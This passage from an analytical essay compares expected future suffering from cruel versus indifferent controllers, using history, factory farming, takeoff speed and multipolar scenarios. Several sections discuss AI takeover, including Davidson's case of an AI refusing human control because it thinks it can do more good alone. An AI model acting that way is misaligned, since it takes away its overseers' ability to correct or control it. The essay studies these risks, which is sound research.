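- *Agential* suffering happens because someone intends harm, out of sadism, hatred of an outgroup or a desire for revenge.
- *Incidental* suffering is a side effect of an efficient way to reach some other goal. The people responsible either don't care about it or would prefer a painless method but won't pay for one. Factory farms keep animals in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to produce meat.
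- *Natural* suffering happens without any powerful agent, as when wild animals starve or fall ill.

Baumann's category of agential suffering is nearly the same as deliberate suffering in this estimate, but it also covers threats. In a war between AI-armed powers, one side might threaten to torture millions of people unless the other gives in, then carry out the threat when the other refuses. If the leader who made the threat would have preferred the enemy to give in, the torture was a tactic, so it belongs in the separate term for conflict.

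80,000 Hours uses the same terms but lists indifference to other groups among the causes of agential suffering. That definition would put some people who merely don't care in the same category as sadists, so it can't be used to compare cruelty with indifference.

Baumann worries less about natural suffering, because nobody has found life elsewhere and there is little reason to expect a vast new natural source of suffering. If people carried wildlife to other planets, the animals' suffering would count as incidental, since people would have caused it. Baumann leaves open whether agential or incidental suffering is larger in expectation and recommends further research on the question.

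### The break-even rule

The expected amount of either kind of suffering is its probability multiplied by its share of resources and its intensity. Deliberate suffering dominates when

P₁ × f₁ × i₁ > P₂ × f₂ × i₂

where 1 stands for deliberate and 2 for incidental suffering. Suppose the chance of lasting deliberate suffering is 0.003, the result of the invented chain of estimates given earlier, and the chance of lasting incidental suffering on a large scale is 0.1. If both would use the same share of resources, deliberate suffering has to be more than 0.1 / 0.003, or about 33, times as intense per unit of resources. The threshold changes in proportion to the shares:

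| Resources behind deliberate suffering, relative to incidental | Intensity needed, relative to incidental |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.3 times |
| The same | 33 times |
| A tenth | 333 times |
| A thousandth | 33,333 times |

Because intensity cannot exceed 1, deliberate suffering with an equal share of resources can dominate only if the intensity of incidental suffering is below 0.03. If the sadists and fanatics use a thousandth of the resources that the indifferent use, that intensity has to be below 0.00003.

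Incidental suffering is likely to be much less intense than deliberate cruelty, because a torturer looks for whatever hurts most, while a factory owner has no reason to make anyone suffer more than production requires and may lose money if the victims become too ill to be useful. Anyone who would rather have a headache for a month than be tortured for a day is treating a day of torture as at least 30 times as bad as a day of headache. A ratio of 33 is easy to reach when the side effect is mild discomfort, but impossible when the side effect is close to the worst possible agony. Most of the resources behind incidental suffering might also go to things that feel nothing, such as steel and concrete, which would further lower the average suffering per unit of resources.

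### Suffering as a by-product

Brian Tomasik described most of the known ways that suffering could arise incidentally on a cosmic scale. His *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) begins with wildlife. Settlers might make other planets habitable and fill them with animals, most of which would die painfully soon after birth. But this would take thousands of years, and digital minds should arrive long before then and not need habitable planets.

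Simulations could matter sooner. An AI could simulate evolution on millions of imaginary planets to learn what aliens might be like, or simulate the battles of an expected war. If the simulations were detailed enough, the creatures in them might feel pain. Baumann adds entertainment as a motive, since today's violent games are harmless only because their characters can't feel.

Tomasik worries about *suffering subroutines*, parts of a larger program that feel something like pain while doing useful work. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) presents the argument as a conversation with a sceptic, who objects that pain helped animals compete with each other, while the parts of a single AI would all serve the same goal. The reply relies on global workspace theory, which explains consciousness as a kind of broadcast. According to the theory, many unconscious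 processes in the brain compete for attention, and about ten times a second the winner's information goes out to all the others, which adjust their memories and plans. An AI might organise its work in the same way, for example by creating research teams that compete for computing power and announce their discoveries to each other. If this kind of broadcasting is enough for consciousness, the teams might be conscious.

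The same reasoning would make a stock exchange a candidate for consciousness, because it broadcasts prices to thousands of trading programs that learn from them. The dialogue treats this as a serious possibility, but many readers will see it as a sign that the theory is too broad. If the theory is too broad, the intensity of this kind of suffering is zero, however much computing the future contains.

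Even if such programs can feel, they may not need to suffer. The dialogue contrasts *gradients of bliss*, where a program learns by moving from pleasure to greater pleasure, with *gradients of agony*, where its reward is brief relief from pain. If both designs work about equally well, a controller who cared even slightly about suffering would choose the first. Althaus and colleagues similarly note that someone who loves nature for its beauty doesn't want the animals to suffer, and might agree to end their pain if the forests stayed as they were. Incidental suffering would therefore occur on a vast scale only if the controller were almost completely indifferent to it, or had to give up something that mattered to them to avoid it.

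Complete indifference is common, though, at least towards beings unlike ourselves. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that an AI faithful to society's present values could preserve its neglect of suffering, even permanently. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, expect indifference to animals to worsen their treatment as resources and to help spread wild animals' suffering. A decent, democratic government could make either mistake. Incidental suffering should be given the higher probability mainly because it can happen under almost any controller, while deliberate suffering requires one of a few unusual types.

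Suffering caused by indifference makes it harder to decide how much harm to attribute to malevolent controllers. A sadist would have factories and research programs too, and the suffering they caused would add to the total harm of the sadist's rule. But if a decent government would have run the same factories in the same way, the suffering from those factories isn't part of the counterfactual harm.

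Tomasik puts the chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. The main argument is that life on a planet's surface uses a tiny fraction of its star's light, and a civilisation that captured much more of it could run vastly more minds. Total suffering would rise unless almost none of those minds suffered. But 70% would be far too high for P₂ in the break-even rule, because it includes deliberate suffering and covers any increase, even a trillionth of a full-scale unit.

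### Mass violence since 1800

So far, fanatical actors appear to have killed far more people than non-fanatical ones. Althaus and colleagues classified deaths from mass violence since 1800 and attributed 174 million (69%) to fanatical actors and 40 million (16%) to non-fanatical ones, leaving about 39 million in neither group. Even if all of those deaths were attributed to non-fanatical actors, fanatics would still account for more than twice as many.

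These percentages imply a total of about 253 million deaths, but the team also gives a total of 266 million. The larger figure covers all 116 events that killed more than 100,000 people, while the team classified only those that killed more than 500,000. Even if fanatics caused none of the missing 13 million deaths, their share would fall only from 69% to 65%.

The definition of a relevant death matters more. The team set out to count only intentional killing, excluding accidental famines and epidemics, but made exceptions for three nineteenth-century atrocities with poor records. One was the Taiping Rebellion, a religious war in China that killed more than 20 million people. The team estimates only about half the Taiping deaths came from direct violence, so a strict count would lower the fanatical total by roughly 10 million.

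Only intentional deaths are counted because they reveal what people want. The law treats murder as worse than manslaughter partly because a murderer is more likely to do harm again. Technology has already reduced deaths from hunger and infection, and much better technology might end them, because hardly anyone wants them. The remaining harm would be harm that powerful people chose. On this view, the Holocaust is a better guide to the far future than the plague, although the plague may have killed more people.

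One critic replied that conquest, not fanaticism, caused the largest atrocities, and gave the Mongols and the European colonial empires as examples. The critic argued that just as many people would have died without ideology. The starting date of 1800 excludes the Mongol conquests. It also excludes most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed more than 15 million people. Slave traders wanted labour and money, so much of the suffering they caused was incidental. Althaus and colleagues answered that pure conquerors don't want eternal suffering for its own sake and would also be open to compromise. That is a good reason to fear fanatics more in the future, but it doesn't show that they did more harm in the past.

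The famines of British India killed 25 to 30 million people. Including them would raise the deaths attributed to non-fanatics from 40 million to between 65 and 70 million, although the team thinks a rigid belief in free markets made those famines worse. Mao's Great Leap Forward killed about 30 million more. A fanatical government caused that famine, but through deluded theories of farming and apparently without intending it. Fanatics can therefore cause enormous incidental suffering, and the 174 million deaths attributed to them don't measure how much suffering anyone wanted. Most of the killers in these events wanted their victims dead or out of the way rather than in pain.

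Some atrocities involved both cruel and indifferent participants. In Indonesia in 1965–66, soldiers and militias killed between 500,000 and a million people in an anti-communist purge that American intelligence encouraged. A critic cited the purge as violence in the service of a supposedly rational, liberal order. The team replied that fanatical anti-communism drove the killings, on the American side as well. But an official in Washington might equally have felt no hatred and considered the deaths acceptable. Death tolls alone are not enough to classify such cases reliably.

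Comparing all deaths from natural causes with deaths from violence would not help predict what a powerful ruler would do. If famine deaths count as harm from indifference, one could also add deaths from epidemics, cancer and old age, and the total would easily exceed deaths from all violence.

### Factory farming

The largest omission from the count is animals, which Althaus and colleagues exclude for practical reasons. They call factory farming arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time and estimate that it kills hundreds of billions of animals a year. At 200 billion a year, the number of animals killed in half a day equals the number of people killed in all 116 atrocities over more than two centuries.

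Mass violence has killed an average of about 1.2 million people a year since 1800. Factory farming now kills roughly 170,000 times as many animals each year. If a farmed animal suffers more than 1/170,000 as much as a victim of mass violence, farms cause more suffering each year than mass violence does on average. Anyone who gives animals even a little weight will find that indifference has caused far more suffering than hatred, though someone who gives them none will disagree.

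Factory farming also weakens the argument that technology makes unintended harm disappear. That argument works for famine, which benefits almost nobody, but works badly for harm that makes a product cheaper. Better technology allowed farmers to keep more animals in less space, and the suffering grew with the industry. Moral argument didn't prevent this either. In *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, Vinding points out that the nineteenth-century writers Gompertz and Moore argued strongly against exploiting animals before factory farming existed, and that the number of animals exploited is still growing.

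It is less clear that anything similar would last for a billion years. Farmers use animals with minds because nobody has a cheaper way to grow meat, and advanced technology might provide one. Baumann also notes that today's farms are far too small to count as a suffering risk. However, the historical comparison may also understate the danger of cruelty, because it includes no examples of cruelty with far-future technology. Past sadists had only human bodies to work on and human helpers, whereas factory farming already uses modern technology.

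One critic thought wild animals' suffering was an even better reason to worry about indifference, estimating it at between a thousand and a quadrillion times worse than any ideological tragedy. The team replied that most of it persists because people lack the means to stop it, and that videos of people rescuing deer from ice attract millions of admiring viewers. Those videos are evidence that people sympathize with an animal they see on camera, but not that they would pay to change the lives of insects and fish, which make up most of the animals alive.

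### A human ruler or a rogue AI

An AI that seized power for itself would probably be indifferent to people rather than cruel, so how one compares cruelty with indifference also affects how one ranks human and AI takeover. In Forethought's note, Davidson argues that human takeover could be worse, citing the sadism and vengefulness of the people likely to seize power and the different ways human and AI minds are formed. Evolution often rewarded cruelty and selfishness in humans, while developers try to reward AI systems for being kind and honest. An AI that ended up with strange aims would have no particular reason to torture anyone.

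Davidson thinks an AI takeover might result from only a partial failure of training. Developers try to teach an AI both to accept human control and to have good values, and they can fail at the first while succeeding at the second. An AI might refuse to obey because it believed it could do more good by itself. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence of disobedience but only moderate evidence of bad values.

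This argument has two weak points. We know roughly what people are like, but the aims of future AI could vary far more, and the systems that take over may come from the bad end of that range. Davidson also expects future systems to learn mostly from automated tasks such as programming, which reward success and do little to encourage kindness.

The comments on Forethought's note include the opposing case. One commenter argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, while many of the aims an AI might have would lead to extinction. The commenter added that once people's physical needs are met, they mostly want things from other people, such as love or to see them cower. Another replied that past conquerors needed helpers, and that a Hitler who could replace anyone with a machine might kill more than 95% of humanity. The first commenter considered this still very different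 from extinction, because the survivors might one day recover.

If only suffering counts, a ruler's need for other people makes the outcome worse, because the dead can't suffer and a dictator who enjoys fear needs living people to feel it. Another commenter observed that causing human suffering doesn't help with most goals, so most AI systems would have no lasting reason to do it. People have many such reasons, including revenge, envy, religious dogma and the wish to keep others in their place.

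Distance might limit a dictator's cruelty. One commenter expected conditions to be bad in the places the dictator could see, somewhat better in the places he could easily contact, and good in most of the universe, since few power-seekers care what happens in other galaxies. Someone replied that a selfish ruler would have no reason to leave those galaxies to anyone else, and might send machines to store all their energy so that he could live longer. The galaxies would then contain neither victims nor happy people, and the outcome would look much like an AI takeover.

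AI takeover could also cause suffering. The standard example of an AI with pointless aims is the paperclip maximiser, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Tomasik thinks such an AI would still do science, perhaps including experiments on creatures that can feel, and would need many intelligent robots to run its mines and factories. If those robots could suffer, human extinction would end human suffering, but the robots' suffering would replace it. The case for preferring AI takeover therefore depends on whether working machines feel pain, which is uncertain.

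The ranking also depends on whether happiness counts. Here is an invented example, with both kinds of value as fractions of the most that all reachable resources could produce:

| | Happiness | Suffering | Net value, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human takeover | 0.3 | 0.001 | +0.299 |
| AI takeover and extinction | 0 | 0.00001 | −0.00001 |

Human takeover is 100 times worse than AI takeover if only suffering counts, but much better if happiness counts equally, because most of the dictator's subjects live well and extinction would eliminate those good lives. Human takeover becomes the worse outcome when a unit of suffering counts for more than about 300 times as much as a unit of happiness (0.3 divided by 0.00099). Two people who agree on every fact about dictators and AI could therefore still disagree about which takeover is worse, because they weigh suffering differently.

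Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* describes a more extreme hypothetical, in which an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. The future would keep nearly all of its value because there would be ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, but the number of victims would be about a million billion times today's human population.

This disagreement has practical consequences. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, weighs astronomical suffering, extinction and the loss of positive value together, partly because reducing one risk can increase another. Research that makes AI more obedient is a likely example, since it lowers the chance of AI takeover but would also give a malevolent ruler a more reliable tool.

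### Good aims that go wrong

Some suffering would come from error rather than cruelty or indifference. Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering has an essay on *near misses*, in which people almost succeed in giving an AI good aims and the small remaining error is disastrous. In the simplest example, an AI has a perfect description of everything people value, but a reversed sign makes it minimise that value instead of maximising it. The result would be the same as if an attacker had reversed the AI's goals, except that nobody would have wanted it. The share of resources and the intensity could both be close to 1.

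A small slip in ordinary life can have the same structure. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign was asked about a suspicious email and typed "legitimate" when he meant to type "illegitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. Replying with gibberish would have done no harm. Engineers can protect an AI against a simple reversal of its goals by having separate teams write and check them. Tomasik hopes that his example of such a reversal is unrealistic.

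The other main example is milder and somewhat more plausible. People ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but it misunderstands how happiness works and creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. Their suffering would be much less intense than under a reversed sign, because the AI would not be trying to cause it. These minds might still fill most of the reachable universe, so f could be close to 1 even though i was small.

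Near misses, such as an AI that pursues a slightly wrong version of human happiness, are possible only when developers come fairly close to giving an AI the right goals. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips would not pursue human happiness at all, and a perfectly designed AI would make no mistake. The risk is therefore highest somewhere in between, and more research could raise or lower it depending on how far developers have already come.

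Tomasik also shows that even a very unlikely reversal could matter. If the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering it could, and a reversed sign would produce nearly the maximum, then a one-in-a-million chance of reversal would roughly double the expected suffering. The millionth is only an illustration, and Tomasik is unsure whether near misses make AI with nearly human values more dangerous overall than AI with alien ones. An AI that slightly misunderstood happiness might still avoid torture, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate people in unbearable pain if the results were useful.

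A near miss can happen under a well-meaning government, so its risk belongs in the baseline for measuring the harm of a malevolent controller. Suppose a government would have a one in 100,000 chance of creating a reversed AI that caused one unit of suffering, and its other mistakes would cause none. A coup by someone with no interest in spreading happiness might remove that chance. If the expected suffering under the usurper were 0.0001 units, the counterfactual harm would be 0.00009 units, a tenth less than the total.

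## How takeoff speed and the number of powers change the estimate

Most of the examples so far assume that one ruler controls everything, but whether anyone could gain that much control depends partly on takeoff speed. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) describes the extreme case, in which an AI becomes superhuman relatively quickly and humans can no longer control it. The AI then has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". A ruler whose AI obeyed would have the same advantage. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the world over years, and weaker systems change economies and armies before the strongest ones arrive.

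### How a lead grows or shrinks

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and both progress at the same rate. Then A's AI becomes good enough to do the research itself, and A's progress speeds up tenfold. When B reaches the same point three months later, A has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. A is still three months ahead on the calendar, but its technological lead is ten times as large as before.

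A has those three months to use the gap. It could break into B's computers, design weapons that B's government can't counter, or persuade its own government to shut B down. If A does nothing, B speeds up too, and the gap stops growing unless AI keeps making research faster. A small lead therefore produces dominance only if the leader acts in time or each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner.

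If AI had made A's research only 10% faster, A would have been 3.3 months' worth of progress ahead when B reached the same point, hardly more than at the start. B could also have bought A's products, hired its staff or stolen its methods. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, similarly summarizes the usual view of a slow takeoff, in which growth resembles the Industrial Revolution, trade and theft spread the technology among many projects, and coalitions form against whoever is ahead.

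Kokotajlo thought this view too reassuring. After the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could plausibly have conquered the world. If a slow takeoff is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, the necessary lead might shrink in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and a company that kept its discoveries secret might hold one for long enough.

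A later reassessment by Kokotajlo, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, found a serious mistake in this argument. Suppose the leader has 300 useful ideas that nobody else has, and its rivals gain 100 ideas a year, so they need three years to catch up. If the rivals speed up to 1,000 ideas a year, mostly by drawing on discoveries open to everyone, they need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to hoard 3,000 ideas. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars with a strong wind behind them. If most of the acceleration comes from the wind, the first car's lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks sharply in time.

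The share of progress made inside the leading project is therefore crucial. In Kokotajlo's example of a shrinking lead, the leader makes 10% of its discoveries itself. Kokotajlo thought that doing 30% of all strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to become dominant. A commenter added that spying and leaks depend on people and may not speed up as much as the technology, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agreed, but was unsure this would outweigh the shrinking of the lead.

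### Speed and the number of powers

A slow takeoff can still end with one power in control. Paul Christiano, whom people often cite for the view that slow progress keeps power spread out, accepted that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, though he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company doesn't have to defeat a government if it can take it over from the inside. Rivals may also merge, or one may fall to a coup whose leader then joins forces with another rival.

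A fast takeoff can leave several powers in place if two rivals are only days apart, or if a spy copies the leading AI halfway through. Nuclear weapons might also protect a country that has fallen behind. In a podcast episode that Rodriguez hosted, the guests argued that AI could make a disarming first strike more effective without making anyone confident enough to launch it, because nobody can test such an attack on the real target. Russia has about 5,600 nuclear warheads, so a strike that destroyed 95% of them would still leave about 280. AI-guided strikes cannot reach command bunkers 700 metres underground, but the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are more vulnerable, so a cyberattack may be the most likely way to get around deterrence.

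Althaus and colleagues expect that several powers could last well beyond the arrival of advanced AI. States have shared the world for practically all of history, and even after the Cold War the United States did not control North Korea or Iran. Several American companies and China are developing the most capable AI, and none has an insurmountable lead. The essay also cites Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, where the forecast gave a 74% chance that transformative AI would lead to a world of many powers.

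The underlying question, Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), contrasts a singleton, or one-power world, with "a multipolar world". Its 59 forecasters put the chance of a singleton at 33%. An earlier Metaculus figure was 50%, from 54 forecasters, with a range of 17% to 74%. These forecasts are weak evidence because so few people made them and the figure moved so much. The question doesn't resolve until 2050, and a singleton could be a democratic world government as well as a dictatorship. A 25% to 50% chance of a one-power world fits all the published figures.

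### When dividing power makes no difference

If suffering is proportional to the resources that harmful rulers hold, the number of rulers doesn't affect its expected amount. For example, the expected harmful share is 1% both when a harmful actor has a 1% chance of holding everything (0.01 × 100%) and when one is certain to hold 1% of everything (1 × 1%).

The same is true of any number of equal powers, if each has a 1% chance of having a harmful ruler:

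| Powers | Chance that at least one ruler is harmful | Share held by each | Expected share in harmful hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 1% |

The second column assumes that the rulers' characters are independent, but the last column doesn't depend on that. More powers make it more likely that someone builds a hell, but make each hell smaller. Althaus and colleagues correctly warn that fanatics who control 1% of the reachable universe could still cause astronomical suffering. In expectation, this is as bad as a 1% chance that they control all of it.

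The equality fails for rulers who want only a limited amount of cruelty. A sadist who wants one private galaxy can have it whether he owns the whole reachable universe or a hundredth of it. If each ruler has a 1% chance of being such a sadist, the expected number of these galaxies is 0.01 with a single power and one with 100 powers, so dividing power multiplies this kind of expected suffering by 100. But one galaxy is such a small part of the total that the increase hardly matters compared with the suffering from rulers who want to produce as much as they can, and for them the proportional rule holds.

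### Neighbours who can restrain a cruel power

A ruler who holds 1% of the world has neighbours who might stop him, which a ruler of the whole world does not. If neighbours prevented lasting suffering in 40% of cases, the expected amount in a world with many powers would be 60% of the amount in a world with one.

The other powers could prevent cruelty through trade. Suppose a sadist controls 1% of all resources and spends a tenth of his share on cruelty. The others could offer him twice what he spends on it, only 0.2% of all resources, if he stops, and he would have more for whatever else he enjoys. But accepting the deal would teach him that cruelty gets him more resources, and others may threaten cruelty to get the same terms. Fanatics are less likely to accept such a deal. People who hold something sacred often treat any compromise over it as a betrayal, and offering them material benefits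 can make them angrier.

The alternative is force, which outsiders have often been unwilling to use. Althaus and colleagues point out that even North Korea, with an economy of only about $30 billion a year, gets away with terrible abuses partly because it could do enormous damage to anyone who intervened. Governments also respect each other's sovereignty and sometimes need a cruel regime as an ally, as Britain and the United States needed Stalin. Yet invasions have ended regimes that internal opposition could not, including the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. An AI-run police force would make revolt even harder, so in a world with many powers, outside pressure may be the only remaining check.

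Strong defences could remove that check. If technology or the distances between stars made every power impossible to dislodge, a harmful regime might last forever inside its borders. A world of many powers would then lose one advantage over a world dictatorship, which has no outsiders to intervene, but it would still be no worse. The same defences would also keep the harmful regime from conquering anyone else, so its share would stay at 1%.

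### Threats and war

AI-armed powers could fight or blackmail each other, which can't happen in a world with one lasting power. These conflicts can also give a harmful ruler a much larger effect than his share of resources would suggest, because a war involves other people's resources too.

Suppose a ruler controls 1% of all resources and uses a tenth of that share for punishment at full intensity. This produces 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of a full-scale unit of suffering. Suppose his rule also adds a 2% chance of a war in which 10% of everyone's resources go to producing suffering at half the maximum intensity, perhaps because both sides carry out threats against each other's captured populations. The war adds 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001, which doubles the total. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how even an unlikely war can add as much expected suffering as the ruler's punishment at home.

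Political scientists explain most wars by a handful of causes, and Althaus and colleagues argue that fanaticism makes four of the usual five worse:

- Overconfidence. Islamic State, with tens of thousands of fighters and perhaps $2 billion, took on a coalition backed by a country that spends hundreds of billions on its armed forces.
- Refusal to compromise. If two sides both regard sovereignty over Jerusalem as sacred, no division of the city will satisfy them.
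- Leaders who don't bear the costs. Fanatics in power almost always set up an autocracy, where the people who would die in a war have little say in whether it begins.
- Promises that nobody believes. Finland fought the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it couldn't trust Stalin to stop at the territory he was demanding.

Fanaticism seems to have little effect on the remaining cause, uncertainty about the other side's strength and resolve. The last item on the list matters most for extortion. People will believe a fanatic who threatens to torture his prisoners unless he gets his way, since he thinks the prisoners deserve it anyway, but they have much less reason to believe him if he promises to spare the prisoners in return for concessions.

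More powers also mean more relationships that can break down. Two powers form one pair, five form ten, and twenty form 190. Most pairs would probably stay at peace, and pairs of democracies very rarely fight. But one fanatical state among twenty would have 19 possible opponents.

Takeoff speed also affects the risk of war. A country that expects its rival to become unbeatable within months has a reason to attack now, even if the rival promises restraint, because nothing would enforce the promise later. A slow takeoff gives governments time to negotiate inspections and limits on weapons, but it also prolongs the period in which they are armed with AI and afraid of each other. A fast takeoff probably increases the risk of war per year, but whether it increases the total risk is less clear.

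### Long competition

The proportional rule also assumes that each power's share stays the same. If a harmful power with 1% of all resources grew 1% a year faster than everyone else, it would match all the others combined after about 460 years, which is a short time for regimes that could last millions of years.

Althaus and colleagues give several reasons why a harmful power might grow faster, or at least become better armed. On average, full democracies spend about 40% less on their armed forces than authoritarian states, and North Korea probably spends around a quarter of its national income on its military and nuclear programme. Fanatics will also use methods that others reject. For example, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan performed lethal experiments on prisoners. The experiments gave them no great advantage, but a future regime might gain more by working digital minds as hard as possible,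 regardless of what those minds felt.

But fanatics also have handicaps, such as bad decisions and a lack of allies, that add up over time, and tolerant societies have usually done better in the long run. A slow takeoff gives these handicaps years to take effect, while a fast one might end the contest when a badly run regime is still ahead. Decent powers could also put off other spending and expand as quickly as fanatics until nothing is left to claim.

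Competition can also change who leads each power. In a race, an official who pauses to check for danger may lose the job to one who doesn't, and a long race gives this more time to happen. A long race also gives voters, courts and company boards more chances to remove a leader they fear. A very fast takeoff may leave no time for either, so the character of the people already in charge when it begins matters more. A long struggle that ends with one winner seems most likely to raise the selection ratio for malevolence, because the winner must have outmanoeuvred every rival, perhaps violently.

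### Unequal power or bad values

The critic who blamed conquest for history's worst atrocities also argued that imbalances of power made conquest possible. The Mongols happened on a very effective way of fighting, and European colonisers had far better technology than the people whose land they took. The critic thought that these imbalances caused the harm and that ideology was incidental, and concluded that the best protection is to give people the power to fight back against anyone who threatens them.

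Althaus and colleagues replied that inequality has the opposite effect, because powers of similar strength fight long and destructive wars, while a much weaker side gives in or loses quickly. They described the years from about 1990 to 2015, when American dominance was at its height, as one of the periods with the least mass atrocity and war between states. On their account, the effect of a great imbalance depends on the values of whoever is dominant. It brought relative peace under a liberal democracy but would lead to genocide under fanatics.

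A single 25-year period is a small sample, and it includes the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which the United States did not use its power to stop. The answer also applies more to wars that harm both sides than to one-sided slaughter. The Mongols and the colonisers killed so many people in part because their victims could not resist effectively.

The critic then argued, more convincingly, that a dominant power's values may drift even if it starts out benevolent, and that nobody has proved they won't. Correcting a ruler against his will requires power over him, so anyone who wants to be sure that a dominant power stays benevolent needs power to be spread out. Another participant resisted this conclusion because empires had also spread good things, such as a tradition of careful philosophy, but did not defend the conquests.

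The estimate multiplies bad values by resources, because serious deliberate harm requires both, and the two sides are arguing about different factors. Under the proportional rule, drift doesn't favour either kind of world, since if each ruler is equally likely to turn cruel, the expected share of resources in cruel hands is the same for one ruler as for a hundred. The critic's case for dividing power therefore depends on neighbours being able and willing to act, while the reply depends on the wars that divided power makes possible. Both effects are real, and we can't tell from history which would be larger between powers armed with advanced AI.

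### The pace and spread of AI in late 2026

The strongest recent evidence for a fast takeoff comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR tests AI systems and their risks, and Anthropic is a leading American AI company. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

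In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies that AI speeds up researchers' work by much more than two times. Better models come partly from more computing power, which AI had not sped up, so progress in methods must have become two to three times as fast. New methods also depend on experiments. If experiments and researchers' work are equally important, the work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra guesses that the speed-up is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. If the speed-up keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

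The same arithmetic is also a reason for caution, because without more computing power for experiments, methods would improve ten times as fast only if researchers' work sped up a hundredfold. AI could supply that work, but running the AI also takes chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 around the doubling. Lorica notes that the result varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

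This evidence raises the estimate only a little. Suppose expected suffering is twice as high in fast-takeoff worlds as in other worlds, because small groups can seize states more easily there. If the evidence raised someone's probability of a fast takeoff from 40% to 50%, their overall estimate would rise by about 7%.

Evidence on how quickly others catch up suggests the opposite. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's delay as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most of the earlier releases that Raschka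 lists were also two to six months behind when they came out, so the delay has not vanished or clearly grown.

Other measures give similar results. The research group Epoch AI found that the delay on its index of general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. Hacking ability, which matters more for seizing power or stealing a rival's AI, seems to spread a little more slowly. In October 2026, Barry estimated that delay at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

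Short delays make it less likely that one company will leave everyone else behind. But a three-month delay matters more when progress is faster. If the pace doubles, three months brings as much progress as six months did before, and if it rises tenfold, as much as two and a half years did. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a plotter inside a company would use those. Open weights also reach malevolent people who could never have built such a system. This adds more to the danger of sabotage and conflict than to the chance that any of them ends up in control.

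Computing power is much less evenly spread than models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If both countries had identical models, the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China. This concentration makes it more likely that one country will dominate, but it doesn't show that one company will, because several competing companies own the American chips.

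The effects of open models and concentrated chips therefore partly cancel out. If the short delays led someone to lower the probability of a one-power world from 35% to 30%, and such a world had twice the expected suffering of a world with several powers, the estimate would fall by about 4%. Given the proportional rule, even a factor of two may be too high. None of this evidence concerns what a cruel ruler would do with his power, which is many times more uncertain.

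### Four cases

Takeoff speed mainly affects who gains control, and the number of powers mainly affects what limits them afterwards. The table compares the four combinations. In the many-power cases, the estimate is the sum of the formula's results for each power.

| | Chance that a small group gains control | Chance that the controller is harmful | Chance of lasting suffering under a harmful controller | Share of resources open to one ruler | Suffering from threats and war |
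|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, one power | Highest, because institutions have little time to react | Depends on the few people in charge at the start | High, with no neighbours to intervene | Everything | Possible just before dominance, then almost none |
| Slow, one power | Lower, because people can see it coming | Highest, if the winner emerges from a long struggle | High, with no neighbours to intervene | Everything | Possible for years, then almost none |
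| Fast, many powers | High within each power | Depends on the few people in charge at the start | Lower if neighbours can act, but they have little time to organise | Only the ruler's part | Highest, with new weapons and few agreements |
| Slow, many powers | Lowest within each power | May rise as competition continues | Lowest if neighbours trade or intervene, higher if defences are unbeatable | Only the ruler's part, which may grow | Lasting, but with more time for treaties |

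## A worked estimate with numbers

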